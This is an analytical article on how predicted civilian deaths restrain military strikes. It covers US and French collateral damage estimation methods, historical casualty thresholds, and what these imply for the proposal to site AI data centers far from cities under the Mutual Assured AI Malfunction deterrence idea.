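# Expected civilian casualties as a restraint on state use of force

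## How expected civilian deaths could hold back an attack

Expected civilian casualties are the number of civilians an attacker predicts a strike will kill or wound. Some armed forces make this prediction using a written method, with tables that give a danger radius for each type of bomb; others presumably rely on a planner's judgement. A commander who learns that bombing an enemy headquarters will probably kill thirty people in the apartment block next door may call off the strike, wait until the residents have left, choose a smaller weapon, or go ahead anyway. Expected civilian deaths can therefore restrain a state that is unwilling to accept them, but it is much harder to say how strong this restraint is and whom it affects.

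The question now matters for deciding where to build AI data centers, the sites where companies train and run AI models on specialised chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend putting large data centers in remote areas. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.) If expected civilian deaths hold attackers back, this advice would put fewer civilians at risk but also remove one reason not to bomb a data center.

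### The advice to build far from cities

The advice is part of a larger proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state tried to build superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, rival great powers would sabotage the project. The prospect of sabotage should deter anyone from rushing to build it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended this position against critics. The sabotage could escalate from spying and covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them, then to "kinetic" (physical) attacks, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are "likely unnecessary", and remote siting is a precaution in case one happens anyway. Attacks on commercial data centers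 have already happened. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, and a Russian drone hit a data center in central Kyiv, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

The paper's advice to build data centers in remote areas follows the nuclear-era principle it calls city avoidance, under which the superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers. Remote data centers would likewise keep cities out of the crossfire. The paper presents this advice, together with several other measures, as a way to curb unintended escalation and limit collateral damage, so that sabotage does not grow into a broader war. Its passage on siting does not discuss whether isolation would also make a data center a more tempting target.

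Hendrycks and colleagues might not regard that as a flaw, because MAIM depends on a believable threat of sabotage and they want data centers to stay vulnerable. They favour formal understandings against fortifying them, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A threat of sabotage is easier to believe if carrying it out would kill few civilians. Delaney comes close to making this point in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which lists remote siting among the policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, because it would allow sabotage "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk". For people with the opposite preference, Delaney suggests hardened data centers and a commitment to severe retaliation, but not remote siting.

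### Which deaths count

The expected civilian deaths from a strike are the average of its possible death tolls, weighted by their probability. A strike with a 10% chance of killing fifty civilians and a 90% chance of killing none has five expected deaths. Only the expected number can restrain an attacker before a strike, because the actual deaths can affect only later strikes.

Estimated and actual civilian casualties can differ a good deal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the American military's instruction on the subject, warns commanders that the estimates are not "ground truth". The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from a hidden ammunition store, and passers-by whose presence nobody could have predicted. Larry Lewis, an analyst who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian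 casualties for the Joint Staff, told the trade publication Defense Daily that he and others observe differences between predicted and actual damage.

A death toll alone is therefore weak evidence about restraint. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) describes a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children. If planners foresaw those deaths and went ahead, the expected deaths failed to restrain them. But if they had no idea that children were inside, their prediction was wrong, and even a commander with the strongest aversion to killing civilians might have given the same order.

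Deaths can also be direct, from blast, fire or collapse, or indirect, from the later loss of power, care or services or from pollution. Every Casualty's *Direct and indirect conflict deaths* gives the example of a sick person who could not reach a hospital because of the fighting. Over a whole war, indirect deaths usually outnumber direct ones. *How Death Outlives War* (Savell, 2023) estimates that 3.6 to 3.8 million of at least 4.5 to 4.7 million deaths in the war zones that followed the attacks of September 2001 were indirect. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, a 2025 overview, cites an estimate of 29.4 million indirect deaths worldwide between 1990 and 2017. That is about a million a year, against some 50,000 recorded deaths a year in conflicts involving states. The twentyfold gap is rough because it compares an estimate with a count, but nobody seems to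 dispute that indirect deaths are more numerous.

Indirect deaths are hard to count even afterwards. Of 43 studies that quantified them in ten Middle Eastern and neighbouring countries, only three gave them as a separate figure, according to *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries*. Predicting them before a single strike is harder still. The American method for estimating casualties mostly covers people and buildings within a certain distance of the explosion, though it calls for special estimates where a strike might break a dam or release a toxic plume. If the formal estimate restrains attackers, it therefore does so mostly because of expected direct deaths. This could matter for data centers, because the MAIM ladder includes attacks on power plants, and a plant in the desert may also supply a hospital in a city.

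### How a prediction reaches the decision

Predicted civilian deaths can restrain a state in four ways, of which military procedure is the most visible. Before a strike, staff produce a collateral damage estimate (CDE), the formal prediction of harm to civilians and civilian buildings. If the estimate exceeds a casualty threshold, which US documents call the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the strike needs higher-level approval. The estimate does not itself prohibit a strike. The Joint Chiefs write that the method should not be the sole justification for holding fire on a legal military target, and CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine center, describes its own version as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". Any restraint must therefore come from the threshold and the person who has to approve the strike.

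Public opinion can restrain leaders before any civilian has died, if they expect voters to turn against a war that kills many foreigners. Political scientists use the term "civilian casualty aversion" for the fall in public support for military action as more foreign civilians die or are expected to die. Public opinion restrains leaders in this way only if the public will find out about the deaths and leaders care what the public thinks.

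A president or general may refuse to kill that many people. A leader's own judgement can hold back an attack even when decisions are made in secret or in a dictatorship, but it is the least predictable of the four restraints because it can change with the person in charge.

States may also hold back because allies could withdraw bases or intelligence and survivors could join the enemy. The Joint Chiefs' procedures account for some of these reactions. Political consequences, as well as harm to civilians, can make a target "sensitive" and send it up for review, and the method allows limits beyond the law, such as those reflecting the sensitivities of foreign partners. Reactions can also change military procedure. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since Defense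 Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the Pentagon's programme for preventing such deaths, and that the blowback may bring part of the programme back.

### A rule for when a state strikes

To keep these pieces apart it helps to write the attacker's choice as a sum. A state strikes if

pB − C − R − λD > 0

where

- p is the chance that the strike works;
- B is the benefit if it does, which could be enormous for a state that believes a rival's AI threatens its survival;
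- C is the operating cost, including the attacker's own losses;
- R is the expected cost of retaliation and political reaction;
- D is the number of expected civilian deaths;
- λ (lambda) is the casualty weight, the cost the decision-maker attaches to one expected civilian death.

All the costs and benefits have to be in the same unit. Only the benefit is multiplied by p, because a missile that misses still costs money and may still kill people.

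Moving λD to the other side and dividing by λ, which is positive for anyone who cares at all, turns the rule into D < D*, where

D* = (pB − C − R)/λ

D* is the number of expected civilian deaths at which the strike stops being worthwhile. It rises with the benefit and falls as the casualty weight grows.

Now suppose the owner moves the target from a suburb to a desert, so that expected deaths fall from D_old to D_new while everything else stays the same. The attacker would have held off in the suburb if D* was no higher than D_old, and strikes in the desert if D* is higher than D_new. The move turns restraint into an attack only when both hold:

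D_new < D* ≤ D_old

In a hypothetical case where the move cuts expected deaths from 500 to 20, it changes the decision only of attackers whose break-even number, D*, lies between those two figures. An attacker with a higher D* would have struck the suburb as well, so the move reduces expected deaths by 480. An attacker with a D* of 20 or less strikes neither site. Whether remote siting is wise therefore depends on the D* of the likely attackers, and someone can believe strongly that expected civilian deaths restrain attacks and still think the move would not change a particular attacker's decision.

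This seems to weaken the comparison with missile silos. Attacking a superpower's silos risked nuclear retaliation, so R was vast and pB − C − R was probably negative, which makes D* negative too. A state in that position does not strike even if it expects no civilian deaths. Moving silos away from cities could therefore have reduced restraint very little, because fear of retaliation already deterred an attack. A data center has no missiles, and R depends on how its government would respond to a strike. R may still be large. Delaney gives fear of escalation as a reason for China to hold back from sabotage, especially from physical strikes on American soil.

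### What the rule leaves out

The rule is a simplified way to set out the considerations in a decision, and heads of state do not solve for D*. The Joint Chiefs do describe a roughly similar weighing, in which operational objectives, risk to friendly forces and strategic risk may, alone or together, outweigh the damage estimate.

λ may not be constant. The hundredth expected death may weigh less on a leader than the first, or the total weight of expected deaths may jump at a casualty threshold. If λD is replaced by another function that always rises with D, the break-even number is the value of D at which that function equals pB − C − R, and the result about moving a target still holds.

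R may also rise with D, since more dead civilians usually mean angrier allies and a stronger case for retaliation. Suppose R = R₀ + rD, with R₀ the reaction to a strike that kills nobody and r the extra reaction per expected death. Then

D* = (pB − C − R₀)/(λ + r)

An attacker who cares nothing for foreign civilians (λ = 0) can still have a finite break-even number, because other people care about those civilians. This also makes λ and r very hard to tell apart from outside, since a government that holds fire out of conscience and one that holds fire out of fear of its allies behave alike as long as the allies object.

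Moving the target changes more than D. According to the Joint Chiefs, each further step of analysis to reduce expected harm adds restrictions on how planners may use a weapon, which can raise the risk to their own forces and to the mission. Over an empty desert they can drop those restrictions, so p rises and C falls. If Delaney is right that remoteness lowers the escalation risk, R falls as well. These changes all raise D* at the new site, so the simple version of the rule probably understates how much a move increases the likelihood of attack. Other effects lower D*, since a site deep inland means a longer flight and may be easier to surround with air defences.

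The rule also compares striking with doing nothing, but an attacker may have other options. If a cyberattack would do nearly the same damage, B should count only what the bomb adds, which may be very little.

### Why restraint is hard to observe

Lists of strikes omit the ones that expected civilian deaths prevented. If a planner estimates that a strike would kill eighty civilians and the commander refuses it, the staff turn to another target, and the only trace is an entry in a classified file, if there is one. Often the commander doesn't have to refuse, because planners who know the commander turns down anything above ten expected deaths will stop proposing such targets.

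Restraint that changes how a strike is carried out is nearly as well hidden, because outsiders see the strike that went ahead but not the rejected plan that was expected to kill more civilians. When enemy defences make the safest direction of attack for civilians impractical, the Joint Chiefs let commanders ignore the recommended direction, replan the strike with different weapons, get the effect by other means, or abort.

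Low death tolls are therefore weak evidence that an army cares about civilians. An army that cares a great deal but fights in a crowded city, where it passes over most of its possible targets, could kill two civilians per strike, and so could an army that cares very little but fights in open country. High tolls are ambiguous as well, because they can result from a low λ, a very valuable target or a bad prediction.

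Records would help if they included the estimate, the decision and the outcome for refused strikes as well as approved ones. The United States still trains people to produce the estimates. The course syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) issued in August includes a casualty estimation worksheet. But a Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was not practical to develop statistics on how much a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties. Lewis replied that it was both practical and needed.

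The record-keeping has since got worse. The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026), the US Department of War's internal watchdog, found that parts of the department had stopped funding the platform that managed civilian-harm data and had lost or reassigned many of the staff. It warned that the department may not comply with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, according to a report that The Intercept (2026) described in July.

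Researchers mostly rely on indirect evidence. Some run survey experiments, which are polls that randomly assign people to read versions of a scenario that differ in one detail, such as how many civilians a strike would kill. Others search the records of past governments for what leaders were told before they decided, or compare cases in which force put more or fewer civilians at risk.

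## How militaries predict civilian deaths before a strike

Outsiders almost never see the estimate for a particular strike, but they can read the rules for making one. In February 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff merged an older manual on estimating casualties with the policy on places that US forces should not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a revised version in December 2015, after campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against Islamic State. In the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, officers boil the method down to five questions that planners must answer before an attack. In plain words they are:

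1. Have we identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected places within reach of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon or way of attacking spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military gain, and does someone more senior have to decide?

Only question 4 calls for a number, and planners usually reach it only when question 3 has failed to get rid of the problem.

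### The no-strike list

Work on question 2 starts long before anyone picks a target. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of places its forces should not attack because they serve civilians or because the laws of war protect them. In the 2015 version, the most sensitive category includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. A less sensitive category covers housing, markets, stadiums, banks, food stores, and power and water supply.

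Staff build the list by searching a national intelligence database for the codes that stand for these functions. Under the 2009 rules, a commander approved the list by approving the codes and the automated search, without reviewing each entry separately. The commands and the Defense Intelligence Agency then check for mistakes, such as coordinates that mark the centre of a city instead of a building, or a name that doesn't match its identification number. A hospital listed with the wrong coordinates has no protection at its actual location.

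If the enemy stores weapons in a school, the command can add a second, hostile code to the school's record, take it off the no-strike list and approve an attack. Under the 2009 rules, if a building had shown no sign of returning to civilian use for twelve months, the command was supposed to have its civilian code switched off, though analysts would keep it under review. If pupils returned after that, their protection would have depended on an analyst noticing.

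Many targets, such as power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. The Joint Chiefs call these "dual-use" and let commanders attack them if the rules for the operation allow it, but require staff to count the civilians inside as civilians. The Joint Staff slides put unidentified buildings in the less sensitive no-strike category. The 2015 tables have no entry for them, but analysts following the 2015 rules must still take account of any building near the target that people could be using, even if its purpose is unclear.

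### Five levels of analysis

Suppose the target is an enemy depot. An analyst outlines the depot on a recent image and marks a hazard area around it, wide enough to cover the effects of nearly any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If the area contains no homes, schools or other civilian places, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops at level 1. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to level 2.

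Each further level assumes a more restricted attack and so permits a smaller hazard area. Level 2 usually assumes a guided weapon. At level 3 the analyst works with one particular warhead and its fuse. At level 4 the warhead has to go off underground or inside the target, and the analyst considers how sturdy the neighbouring buildings are. If the estimate is low at any of these levels, the strike may go ahead under the conditions assumed at that level. Planners who want a low estimate therefore have to accept a more careful attack, so the prediction can change a strike even when nobody has counted any civilians.

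A bomb can still injure people just outside the hazard area. At levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs set the margin so that a person standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, they base it on damage to buildings (less than 1%), assuming that people indoors are mostly hurt when the building collapses on them or throws debris. If a hundred people stood in the open just beyond the edge at level 3, nearly ten could suffer serious wounds even with a low casualty estimate. The real number would usually be smaller, because the staff who calculate the distances round them up and crowds rarely stand right at the edge.

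How much risk counts as low is a choice. French forces use the same five levels, and CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014) presents the method as fully interoperable with the American and NATO versions. But the French Defence Staff sets how much risk civilians may face at levels 1 to 4, and can vary it for each theatre of war. CICDE gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. For the hundred people at the edge, a 0.1% risk means an average of one casualty in every ten strikes, while a 10% risk means ten in every strike. A general can therefore reduce civilian deaths by lowering this figure, without refusing any target.

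The Joint Staff slides list "NO" in the casualties row for levels 1 to 4. No one records an expected number of casualties for strikes that pass at those levels, so D is zero in the rule for when a state strikes. The true D is small but not zero, so an air force that carries out thousands of these strikes will kill some civilians whom no estimate included.

### Counting people in an invented warehouse

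An analyst reaches level 5 when the earlier levels have all come out high. Some targets go there automatically, among them dual-use sites, places that might release a toxic cloud, and targets where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields. At this level the analyst estimates casualties:

expected casualties = people in the hazard area × share expected to be killed or wounded

Planners can rarely count the people inside the hazard area, so an analyst estimates the number by multiplying the floor space there by the number of people typically found per 1,000 square feet in that kind of building. The regional commands are responsible for these figures, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces tables of them. Each type of building has one figure for day, one for night and one for special occasions such as religious holidays. The published form lists houses,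 schools, hospitals, factories and warehouses, but the figures are all blank.

The share is either 1 or 0.25. It is 1 for people outdoors, so everyone in the affected part of a park or market counts as a casualty. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half.

Now put an invented civilian warehouse next to the depot. It has one floor of 20,000 square feet, and half of that lies in the hazard area. Assume that warehouses in this region hold 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.2 at night. The affected half then holds 20 people by day and 2 at night. If the building touches only the outer half of the radius, the sums are

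- by day, 20 × 0.25 = 5 casualties
- at night, 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which the analyst rounds up to 1

Small changes in the setting move the result a long way, as these variations on the same warehouse show.

| Situation | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the target, touching only the outer half of the radius | 5 | 1 |
| Beside the target, with one corner in the inner half | 20 | 2 |
| The warehouse is itself a dual-use target, and all of it counts | 40 | 4 |
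| The same dual-use target, but the weapon reaches only a quarter of it | 10 | 1 |

The jump from 5 to 20 comes from the two-value share. Moving the aim point a few metres, so that the corner falls outside the inner half, cuts the estimate by three quarters, although the real danger to the workers surely changes by less. The last two rows reflect a change in the rules. In 2009, analysts had to count everyone in a dual-use building, even if the weapon could reach only part of it, unless they had better information about who was inside. Since 2015 they may count only the people in the part within reach, which lowers the estimate for any very large site.

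The time of day matters because of the casualty threshold. If the threshold were 3 casualties in the first situation, the daytime strike would exceed it and the night strike would not. The analyst would record the estimate as low and add the note "Night attack only". The prediction would delay the attack by some hours and reduce expected casualties from 5 to 1, but the military would still bomb the depot.

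The worksheet total differs from D because it counts the wounded as well as the dead, so 5 expected casualties might mean one or two deaths. It is also deliberately high, because the Joint Chiefs base the table on standard maximum occupancy and the analyst rounds the total up. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs warned staff never to present it as an expected "casualty count". If nothing else went wrong, actual deaths should usually be lower than the estimate.

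### What the estimate leaves out

The warehouse figures assume that the building is nearly empty at night. If the owner started a night shift last month and 20 people are now inside the hazard area, a strike that the analyst expected to cause 1 casualty should be expected to cause 5. The Joint Chiefs call estimates "perishable" and want images no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend that to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. Watching the site long enough to learn its routine gives a better estimate, but it stays valid only while the watching continues.

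The method for predicting civilian deaths leaves out passers-by even when surveillance is good, and the French version has the same gap. It omits them because an analyst can't know whether, say, a bus will pass during the strike. But this counts their deaths as zero, when a guess based on ordinary traffic would be closer to the truth.

Casualty estimates also leave out secondary explosions. The 2009 list of exclusions does not mention them, but the Joint Chiefs had added them by 2015, reasoning that nobody can measure or predict them consistently. If the enemy depot is full of ammunition, the blast could flatten the whole warehouse, including the half outside the hazard area, but the casualty estimate would be the same as if the depot held no explosives.

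Some attacks need no formal estimate. The method does not apply to tank guns or to most guns and small rockets on aircraft, whose danger depends much more on where the rounds scatter than on the size of each explosion. When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew may make a quick verbal estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a "degraded mode" with more risk. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs also had no joint method for cyberattacks, for which they noted that physical distance may matter less than the number of links between two networks. A state that sabotaged a rival's data center with malicious code would be acting largely outside this system.

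Indirect deaths are also mostly missing, apart from the special estimates for floods and toxic releases. Lines that carry electricity to civilians are on the no-strike list, but if a strike on something else can't avoid damaging one, and nothing else civilian is at risk, the result is still "low" at level 5, so the loss of power adds no expected casualties. French doctrine is more demanding in principle. CICDE gives the example of a power plant that supplies a hospital, and asks planners to make a particular effort to estimate how its loss would affect civilians. But it gives no formula for this, and its level 5 figure covers the damage done by the weapons themselves.

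The two countries also differ over crowds that come to protect a target. Both leave voluntary human shields, civilians who choose to stand in the way of an attack, out of the estimate because they treat them as taking part in the fighting. The Americans count shields whose motives they can't establish. CICDE adds that civilians who gather at a place to discourage an attack, without blocking enemy forces, keep their protection and belong in the estimate. A hundred protesters outside a headquarters might therefore raise D by up to a hundred for a French commander but not at all for an American one.

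### When planners have the wrong target

These gaps are probably less serious than misidentifying the target. In both versions of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, according to reports from operations. But the estimate begins only after identification is finished. In 2009 the analyst's first question was whether "I" can identify the object. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs changed it to whether the object has been identified, explaining that identification was not primarily the estimator's responsibility.

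Estimates of civilian deaths can be far too low when analysts misidentify a building. Analysts count a target's neighbours and the civilians in a dual-use building, but treat the occupants of a barracks as soldiers. If the barracks is really a school, the estimate leaves out everyone inside. A poor guess about the number of workers in a warehouse might put the estimate off by a factor of two or three, whereas misidentifying a building can result in a hundred deaths when the estimate was one.

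It would be simple to include this risk. If E is the estimate for the neighbours, q is the chance that planners have the wrong building, and N is the number of civilians whom the strike would then hit inside it, the casualties to expect are

E + qN

With E = 1, a 5% chance of error and 100 people inside, the expected death toll is 6, but the worksheet still shows 1. The chance of error, q, is hard to estimate. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate but gave no percentage. Analysts who have just convinced themselves that a building is a barracks are also badly placed to judge how often they are wrong.

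The best-known example is from 29 August 2021, when a US drone fired a missile at a car in a Kabul courtyard during the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Those in charge believed that the driver worked for the Afghan branch of Islamic State and was carrying explosives. He was Zemari Ahmadi, an employee of an American aid organisation. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended it at first and admitted the mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found no violation of the laws of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and he reported that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. The planners had misidentified the driver and also missed people moving into the hazard area. Their belief that they had found a bomber probably made the child easier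 to overlook.

The strike on the Minab school is harder to classify. Schools are in the most sensitive category of the no-strike list, so a correct and current entry should at least have forced someone to question the strike. A school can still be hit if the database lists a former military use or the wrong location, if a command has removed its protection, or if a weapon aimed at something nearby misses. If the planners thought the building was military, even a threshold of zero expected civilian casualties might have allowed the strike.

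### How accurate the estimates are

No public figures show how often the estimates are right. The Joint Staff slides claim that no nation had ever gone to such lengths to reduce civilian casualties and describe computer models, weapons tests and observations from combat, but they do not compare predicted with actual casualties.

On paper, at least, Larry Lewis has a stronger case than the Pentagon when he argues that it is practical to compile statistics comparing predicted civilian harm with the harm assessed after strikes. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to keep their assumptions in the electronic file on each target, and staff judge the harm after a strike in what the Joint Chiefs call a collateral damage assessment. Comparing the two would mean matching one file with another. The assessment after the strike is probably the less reliable part, because video from above can't show who is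 under the rubble and American forces often have nobody on the ground to ask.

In December 2021 the New York Times published an investigation by Azmat Khan, who had obtained the Pentagon's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, mostly from the air war in Iraq and Syria, and had visited many of the sites. She found repeated failures of intelligence and identification, and deaths that the military had missed or undercounted. Her findings are strong evidence that predictions fail in serious ways, but weaker evidence of how often they fail, because the files covered only strikes that had led to a report of civilian casualties. A 2022 RAND review requested by Congress concluded that the Pentagon was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm. If that is right, its own counts of civilian deaths are a poor standard for judging its predictions.

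Even with good records, it would be hard to test the estimates fairly, because commanders approve strikes partly on the basis of those estimates. Suppose that a hundred planned strikes would each kill 12 civilians on average, and that estimators predict 6 deaths for half of them and 18 for the other half. Their estimates are right on average. If commanders approve only strikes with estimates below 10, they will approve the fifty estimated at 6, all of which should have been refused because they kill 12 civilians each on average. The records of those fifty strikes will show twice as many deaths as predicted, although the method has no built-in bias. This is another reason to keep records of refused strikes.

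Rare disasters make casualty estimates harder to check. If one strike in a hundred hits the wrong building and kills 50 people, these errors alone add an average of half a death per strike. A reviewer who picks 50 strikes at random has about a 60% chance of finding no such error, and would then probably report that the estimates were accurate.

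## Casualty limits and who must approve a strike

A strike expected to cause more civilian casualties than the threshold allows needs approval from someone more senior, so how much the threshold restrains an army depends on who decides and how long they take.

### A strike just below the limit and one just above it

From autumn 2015, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, could order strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians without approval from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Common Dreams (2016), a left-wing news site, reported this, citing USA Today.

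If Islamic State makes bombs in a house with families living on both sides, and a strike is expected to kill nine civilians, the strike is under the limit and an officer in MacFarland's headquarters can approve it. Staff first check that it is the right house, and a military lawyer looks at the plan. The officer then weighs destroying the bombs against the nine expected deaths and, if the strike seems worth it, tells the aircraft to attack. This can take minutes. The officer may still refuse, and the law still applies to strikes under the limit. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions bans attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain, and killing nine civilians to destroy one rifle would surely be excessive.

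If the estimate is 12, the officer can try to get it down to 10 by using a smaller bomb or waiting until some of the neighbours go out. The officer can also abandon the target or call Central Command. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who was MacFarland's deputy for operations, told Defense Daily that he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, and ask for authority to go up to 15. He said Austin told him to do as he saw best "100 times out of 100". If Austin had doubted a strike, the request could have gone on to the defense secretary or the president.

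The rule for when a state strikes can take account of this call. Let K be the cost of asking, which is mostly the risk that the target leaves before the answer arrives. A strike is worth λ(D* − D) to the officer, so above the limit the officer goes ahead only if

D < D* − K/λ

If an officer has a limit of 10 expected civilian deaths, a break-even number, D*, of 40, and a superior who always says yes, the limit's effect depends on K, the burden of asking for approval, measured in expected deaths. When K is 5, the limit stops strikes with 35 to 39 expected deaths, and those with 11 to 34 go ahead after approval. When K is 35, the limit stops every strike above 10. K is large for a man in a car, who may be gone before approval arrives, and tiny for a building such as a headquarters or data center, which will still be there in the morning.

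Staff can also lower the estimate by making small changes to the plan, such as moving the aim point in the warehouse example. A planner with an estimate of 12 and a limit of 10 has a reason to make such changes. Some of them protect people, but others lower only the estimate. If the Pentagon ever released its estimates, and they included many strikes at 9 and 10 but hardly any at 11 or 12, that would show that the limit had changed what planners did, but not whether fewer people had died.

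### Where the number came from

Gersten traces casualty limits to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. An armed drone had found Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, getting into a car with four people around him. The air commander wanted to fire, but a Central Command lawyer said that nobody could prove the four were bodyguards, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Gersten says, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. A general with a limit of 6 could then approve a strike expected to kill 4 civilians, whatever the lawyers thought.

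This is one man's memory twenty years later, and he clearly resented the lawyers. But if he is right, commanders wanted the limit partly because it gave them permission to cause civilian casualties up to that number. An officer with a limit of 6 may come to treat 4 expected civilian casualties as acceptable before considering what the target is worth.

### Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to personally authorise any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air war, said at a July 2003 briefing that planners had brought Rumsfeld more than 50 such strikes and he had approved all of them. World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet that relayed the briefing, reported more than 20,000 air strikes in three weeks, so roughly one in 400 went to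 Rumsfeld. When Senator John Kerry asked the Pentagon about these approvals in 2009, he gave the limit as 50 (Common Dreams, 2009), but Human Rights Watch and Defense Daily both give 30.

If Rumsfeld had been rejecting one request in ten, the chance of 50 approvals in a row would have been about half a percent. So he was rejecting few or none of the strikes that reached him, and if pilots flew them all, he accepted more than 1,500 expected civilian casualties. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the Air Force reviewed strikes for civilian harm "with excruciating pain". The limit may still have saved lives if staff redesigned or dropped many plans to avoid troubling the defense secretary.

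It is also unclear whether these were the most dangerous strikes. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the Pentagon in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team used old census figures to estimate how many people lived near a target.

### From zero to ten against Islamic State

When the United States began bombing Islamic State in 2014, the limit on expected civilian deaths was zero for most targets. Gersten says it varied with the target. A man as important as Osama bin Laden might justify 30 deaths, while a low-level commander justified none. According to a 2016 WBUR article by the political scientist Neta Crawford, the Americans had flown about 7,400 strikes in Iraq and Syria by January 2016 and acknowledged 15 civilian deaths. That is one acknowledged death in about 500 strikes. A limit of zero would lower the figure, but so would poor counting, and Azmat Khan's later investigation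 found many examples of it.

The limit then rose. USA Today dated the change to autumn 2015 and Defense Daily to the end of 2016, though they may be describing different steps. Military Times (2016) linked the greater tolerance to the strategy Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced in October 2015, which called for recapturing Ramadi, more raids on Islamic State's leaders and more pressure on its capital, Raqqa. Washington wanted faster results, so B in the rule had gone up, and that was enough to raise the limit even if nobody cared less about civilians.

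American officials told USA Today that more civilians died because of the higher limit. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that counts civilian deaths from air strikes, told Defense Daily that there was "strong evidence" that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. He may well be right, but the fighting moved into Mosul and Raqqa at about the time the limit rose, and an army would probably have killed more civilians there even with an unchanged limit.

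A casualty limit applies to the estimate of civilian deaths made before a strike, so it cannot prevent deaths that the estimate misses. This happened in the worst single case in Mosul. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside and would have refused if he had.

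David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, argues that the zero limit was too strict. He told Defense Daily that it slowed the campaign and so gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He could be right, in which case fewer people died per strike but more died overall. Testing this would require an estimate of how many people Islamic State killed in each extra month it held a city, which Deptula did not give.

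In 2018 the Pentagon removed the limits from its doctrine. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, said the department had not found them "either effective or useful", which is plausible if Austin did grant every request. Garlasco also thought the limit served little purpose, because it relied on predicted deaths that nobody compared with the actual ones. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disagreed, saying the limit forced people to discuss, before a campaign began, how many civilian deaths were acceptable. The commander of a campaign can presumably still reserve the riskiest strikes for senior officers, but outsiders have lost the only figure they could compare from war to war.

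### Israel after 7 October 2023

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley 2024) is the most detailed account of an army loosening its limits. The New York Times investigation is based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Israeli procedure had four levels of risk, allowing zero, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, though they could sometimes risk 5 deaths and, rarely, 10 or more. About seven hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military leadership made 20 the standard.

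| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2023, 1 pm | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10:50 pm | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The daily limit ends |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
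| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

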